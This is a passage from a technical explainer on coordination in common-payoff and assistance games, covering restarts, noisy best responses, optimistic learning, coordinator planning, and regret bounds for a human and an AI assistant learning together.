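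Restarts are easy to program, can run in parallel, and worked well in the generated games that Emmons and colleagues tested. But a designer rarely knows p, and so cannot tell whether the best result found so far is optimal.

The probability p can also shrink exponentially as a problem grows. Suppose Ruth and Omar plan 20 separate meetings at once, each with the usual payoffs. If Ruth moves first, she copies Omar's starting plan for every day, so only about one random start in a million leads to café A on all 20 days. The best plan from a thousand runs will typically have about 17 days at A, worth 188 out of a possible 200. Because the days don't affect each other, a designer could search each day separately, and a few restarts per day would be enough.

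### Joint changes by small groups

When no single player can improve the plan, a program can test joint changes by pairs of players, then by groups of three, and so on. With ten players and ten strategies each, changes by up to two players lead to 3,735 other plans, and changes by up to three lead to 91,215. If the program tests every change up to a given group size and finds no improvement, only a larger group might still be able to improve the plan.

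Testing joint changes by two players takes much more computation in games with many steps. Finding their joint best response means solving a Dec-POMDP, whereas finding one player's best response only requires solving a POMDP. If the team has only two members, such as a human and a robot, testing all their joint changes means solving the original problem.

A program can instead test a few joint changes that a designer expects to matter. In the paperclip game, swapping the meanings of two demonstrations in both policies at once turns the reversed code into the natural one. This test takes little computation, but the designer must anticipate that meanings might be reversed.

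### Noisy best responses

Players can also escape a poor equilibrium by making occasional mistakes. In log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume analysed in 1993, one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders its strategy. Player i chooses strategy x with probability

e^(uᵢ(x, s₋ᵢ)/τ) / Σ_y e^(uᵢ(y, s₋ᵢ)/τ),

where y ranges over all of that player's strategies. This is the softmax rule, but here each player actually plays one pure strategy until its next turn. If Ruth goes to A by mistake and Omar is the next to reconsider, he will probably join her there.

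In a game with an exact potential P, the share of time that the players spend at a combination s is, in the long run, proportional to

e^(P(s)/τ).

To see why, suppose two combinations s and s′ differ only in player i's strategy. When player i reconsiders, the odds of choosing s′ over s are e^((uᵢ(s′) − uᵢ(s))/τ). This equals e^((P(s′) − P(s))/τ), because the player's payoff and P change by the same amount. If the shares of time follow the formula, moves from s to s′ are therefore as frequent as moves back, so the shares stay the same.

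In a common-payoff game, P is the shared payoff, so as τ approaches zero, the players spend nearly all their time at the best joint plan. The table shows the long-run shares for the café game and the average number of turns to get from (B, B) to (A, A).

| τ | Both at A | Both at B | At different cafés | Turns from (B, B) to (A, A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 26% | 16% | 10 |
| 2 | 87% | 12% | 1% | 43 |
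| 1 | 98% | 2% | 0.01% | 810 |
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 326,000 |

With less noise, the friends spend more of their time on the best plan in the long run, but they take longer to reach it. To leave (B, B), one friend has to make a choice that lowers the payoff by 6, which happens with probability of about e^(−6/τ) per turn, where τ is the noise level.

Whether players can reach a better policy pair depends on the lowest payoff they must pass through, which may be higher than the lowest in the table. In the climbing game, they can go from a payoff of 7 to 11 through payoffs of 6, 5 and 0, so the penalties of −30 don't block them.

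A program can start with a lot of noise and reduce it gradually. Hajek proved in 1988 that a closely related method, simulated annealing, reaches a global optimum with probability approaching 1 if τ = c/ln t at turn t. The constant c must be at least the depth of the deepest trap, which is 6 in the café game. With c = 6, τ falls very slowly, reaching 1 after about 400 turns and 0.5 after about 163,000.

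Blume's formula assumes that players move one at a time and can switch to any of their strategies. Jason Marden and Jeff Shamma showed in 2012 that modified versions still favour the highest potential when players move simultaneously, can reach only some strategies from their current one, or know only the payoffs they have received. In a game with many steps, a program can treat each entry in a policy as a separate player. Each turn then revises the action for one situation, so the program never has to choose among all possible policies at once.

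### Optimistic updates

An optimistic player gives extra weight to the good results an action could bring if the other player cooperated. In a method that Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed in 2000, each agent records the highest payoff it has received from each action. After enough exploration of the climbing game, the row agent has recorded 11, 7 and 6 for its three actions, and the column agent 11, 7 and 5. They therefore choose a0 and b0 and earn 11.

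This extreme optimism fails when payoffs are random. If the payoff for (a1, b1) were 0 or 14 with equal probability, its average would still be 7, but both agents would remember 14 and settle on that pair. The Pareto Actor-Critic algorithm of Christianos and colleagues instead trains each agent as if the others would choose the actions that are best for everyone.

The risk-seeking objective of Sinha and colleagues makes the degree of optimism adjustable. If X is the total reward, each agent maximises

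(1/λ) ln E[e^(λX)].

When λ is close to 0, this is nearly the ordinary average, and a larger λ gives more weight to the best outcomes. In the café game, using the ordinary average, Ruth goes to A only if the chance of finding Omar there is above 37.5%. This threshold falls to 11.5% when λ is 0.5 and to 1.8% when λ is 1.

But if Omar is certain to be at B, no value of λ makes A attractive, so optimism cannot move the players away from a pure equilibrium. This is one reason Sinha and colleagues combine optimism with partial updates, which keep the partner's policy mixed for longer.

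This objective also treats a partner's randomness the same as luck. Suppose Ruth could stay at home with a lottery ticket that pays both friends 12 one time in ten. The ticket is worth 1.2 on average, but with λ = 1 its value is 9.7, so Ruth would choose it over a certain 6 at café B. The algorithm corrects this choice when it later returns to the ordinary average, but by then the search may have moved in the wrong direction.

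### Planning for both players at once

A planner can avoid getting stuck at a poor equilibrium by choosing both policies together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this with a construction by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013), in which an imaginary coordinator sees only the information that all the players share. At each step, the coordinator gives each player a rule that assigns an action to every piece of private information the player might have. The players then apply their rules to the private information they actually have. Because the coordinator is a single decision-maker, its problem is a POMDP, and solving it gives a globally optimal policy pair.

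For most teams, this POMDP is enormous because the coordinator must track the probability of everything the players might have observed. In Dec-Tiger, a player who has listened ten times has heard one of 1,024 possible sequences of growls, so there are over a million possible pairs of sequences for two players.

An assistance game is much easier because the only private information is θ, which never changes. The hidden state is therefore just the world state and θ, however long the game lasts. The coordinator also has the same belief about θ as the robot, so the robot can carry out the plan by tracking its own belief.

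The coordinator's problem is still large, because the human's rule must give an action for every possible θ. With five actions for each player and ten possible values of θ, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, rules for the human. Combined with the robot's five actions, this gives the coordinator about 49 million choices at every step.

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through these rules. Once the robot's plan is fixed, a human who knows θ can work out her own best action, and what she would do under one θ does not affect what she should do under another. Let σ be a robot plan that consists of an action aᴿ now and a further plan v(aᴴ) for each action aᴴ that the human might take. If the state is s, the value of σ is

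V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max_{aᴴ} Σ_{s′} T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) V_{v(aᴴ)}(s′, θ).

The robot then chooses the plan with the highest average value under its belief about θ. The planner considers five actions per step instead of 49 million. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal and that each step of exact planning takes less time and memory, by a factor equal to the number of human rules.

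With this update, the robot evaluates each plan against the human's best reply to that plan, rather than against her old policy as in iterated best response. In the café game, Ruth would compare the 10 she gets if Omar follows her to A with the 6 she gets if he follows her to B, and would choose A wherever he started. The same comparison finds the global optimum in every common-payoff game, because the best plan with its best reply is the best joint plan. In the paperclip game, the robot has only 27 policies, and checking each against the human's best reply finds the equilibrium worth 69.27. But the number of plans grows very quickly as games get longer.

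In experiments by Malik and colleagues, the new update made exact planning faster by several orders of magnitude and let approximate planners find substantially better policies. The approximate planners could handle larger problems, such as a cooking task in which the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup but cannot tell the robot which. In the solutions to these larger problems, the human chose some actions that were worse in themselves but gave the robot more information about her goal.

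The update can also allow for human mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by how likely she is to choose each one. Her choices may follow the softmax rule or any other rule based on the value of each action. The resulting robot plan is best for a human who chooses that way, but the planner has to predict how a person will respond to a robot she has never met.

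### Learning together over many rounds

A coordinator plans both policies before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues asked whether a human and an assistant can instead learn good policies separately while they play. Their game lasts T rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference θ and acts. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The preferences can follow any sequence that is fixed before play begins.

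To measure success, the paper defines the α-assistance regret as

αG\* − G,

where G is the total reward that the players earn and G\* is the total that the best fixed policy pair would have earned on the same preferences. If this regret grows more slowly than T, the players' average reward eventually reaches at least a share α of the best pair's average.

Finding that best pair by comparing every pair is infeasible even in a small game, because with ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ policy pairs. But the human can easily work out her best response to any assistant policy, so it is enough to search over assistant policies.

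An assistant policy works like a menu. Each item pairs a human action with the assistant's response, and the human picks the item that best suits her current preference. Adding an item can never make her worse off, but it helps less when the menu already has many good items. For example, a second way to ask for tea adds little. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and good approximation methods exist for them. The menu has one place for each human action, so the task is to fill a fixed number of places as well as possible.

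The algorithm first allows fractional menus, in which each human action has several possible responses with weights that add up to 1. Rating these menus with a suitable concave function removes the poor local optima. The algorithm then uses the weights to draw an actual menu at random, which can lose some value. Suppose each of ten human actions has weight 1/10 on the response a person wants. The concave function rates this menu as if she were certain to get that response. But if the draws are independent, the response is missing from the menu with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so she finds it with probability of only about 65%. If the same total weight is spread evenly over more actions, this probability falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, but never below it. The players' learning algorithms guarantee this 1 − 1/e share.

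No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger one unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved by fast randomised algorithms that may sometimes miss a "yes" but never give a false one. If RP equalled NP, such algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof uses games in which the human's actions are only signals. Suppose she has k signals, and each response by the assistant satisfies a set of preferences. The players can use at most k different responses, so they need to choose k responses whose sets together cover as many preferences as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage.

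### A stable human and an adaptive assistant

The two players also have to coordinate while they learn. In the algorithm of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human computes a policy for both players from the preferences seen so far and follows her half. The assistant does not know its half, so it tries responses and learns from the rewards. Whenever the human's policy changes, some of what the assistant has learned becomes outdated.

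The paper proves that the total regret is at most two main parts plus a small allowance for bad luck. The first part is the regret that the human's computed policies would have if the assistant followed its half perfectly. The second is the reward that the assistant loses while it adapts to changes in the human's policy. The human's algorithm should therefore change its policy rarely, and the assistant's algorithm should adapt quickly to each change.

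To keep the human's policy stable, the algorithm seldom changes the weights of the fractional menu. It also reuses the same random numbers whenever it converts weights into a menu, so the policy changes only when the weights do. The number of changes grows roughly as √T. The assistant runs a separate learning program for each human action, and each program keeps trying responses that have recently done badly, in case they have become useful.

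With these algorithms, regret grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. The average regret per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players share a code, they can reduce the growth in regret to roughly √T, and halving the average then takes only about four times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on √T. When the human's policy changes, she plays a prearranged random sequence of actions as an alert, then spells out the assistant's new policy in code. With ten actions each and a million rounds, the alert takes 12 rounds and the policy takes ten.

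The guarantee fails if the preferences can depend on how the players have behaved. Suppose there are three preferences but only two human signals, and the assistant has to name the preference. The best fixed pair of policies is right in at least two thirds of the rounds. But an opponent who knows how the players choose can always pick a preference that the assistant will name correctly with probability at most 1/2. The players therefore do worse than the best fixed pair by at least 1/6 per round on average, however long they play.

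A real person would also have to follow the human algorithm for the guarantee to hold. People may change their habits more often than the algorithm does, and few would calculate a policy for their assistant.

### When each best response is cheap

If the probability of each θ is known, both best responses in a one-round assistance game are quick to compute. The human compares the items on the menu for each θ, and the assistant compares the average rewards of its responses to each human action. But if P ≠ NP, no fast method built from these steps can always earn more than 63% of the best payoff. For any larger share, some runs of iterated best response must either take a very long time or stop below that share.

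Iterated best response does not guarantee even 63%. Suppose a person has one of ten equally likely requests and can press one of ten buttons, and the pair scores 1 if the assistant fulfils the request and 0 otherwise. If she always presses the first button and the assistant always fulfils the first request, they score 0.1 on average. Neither can improve this by changing policy alone, so under the strict tie rule they stay there, although they would score 1 if each request had its own button.

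A small change to the procedure avoids this. The program changes the assistant's response to one human action, computes the human's new best response, and keeps both changes if the payoff rises. If the second button now fulfils the second request, the human will use it, and the payoff rises to 0.2. Eight more such changes bring it to 1. Each test changes both policies but takes only slightly more computation than an ordinary best response.

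If rewards are never negative, this search can stop only at a policy pair that earns at least half of the best payoff. Let F(S) be the expected payoff of menu S when the human chooses from it optimally. Let sⱼ be the item for human action j in the menu where the search stops, and oⱼ the corresponding item in the best menu O. Because returns diminish and no replacement helps,

F(S + oⱼ) − F(S) ≤ F(S − sⱼ + oⱼ) − F(S − sⱼ) ≤ F(S) − F(S − sⱼ).

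When we sum over all human actions, the left side is at least F(O) − F(S) and the right side is at most F(S), so F(O) is at most 2F(S). Ignoring improvements below a small fixed fraction of the current payoff keeps the number of steps manageable and weakens the guarantee only slightly.

The search can still miss the best pair. In the paperclip game, no change to a single response improves the reversed code, even after the human adapts, though that code earns over 98% of the best payoff.
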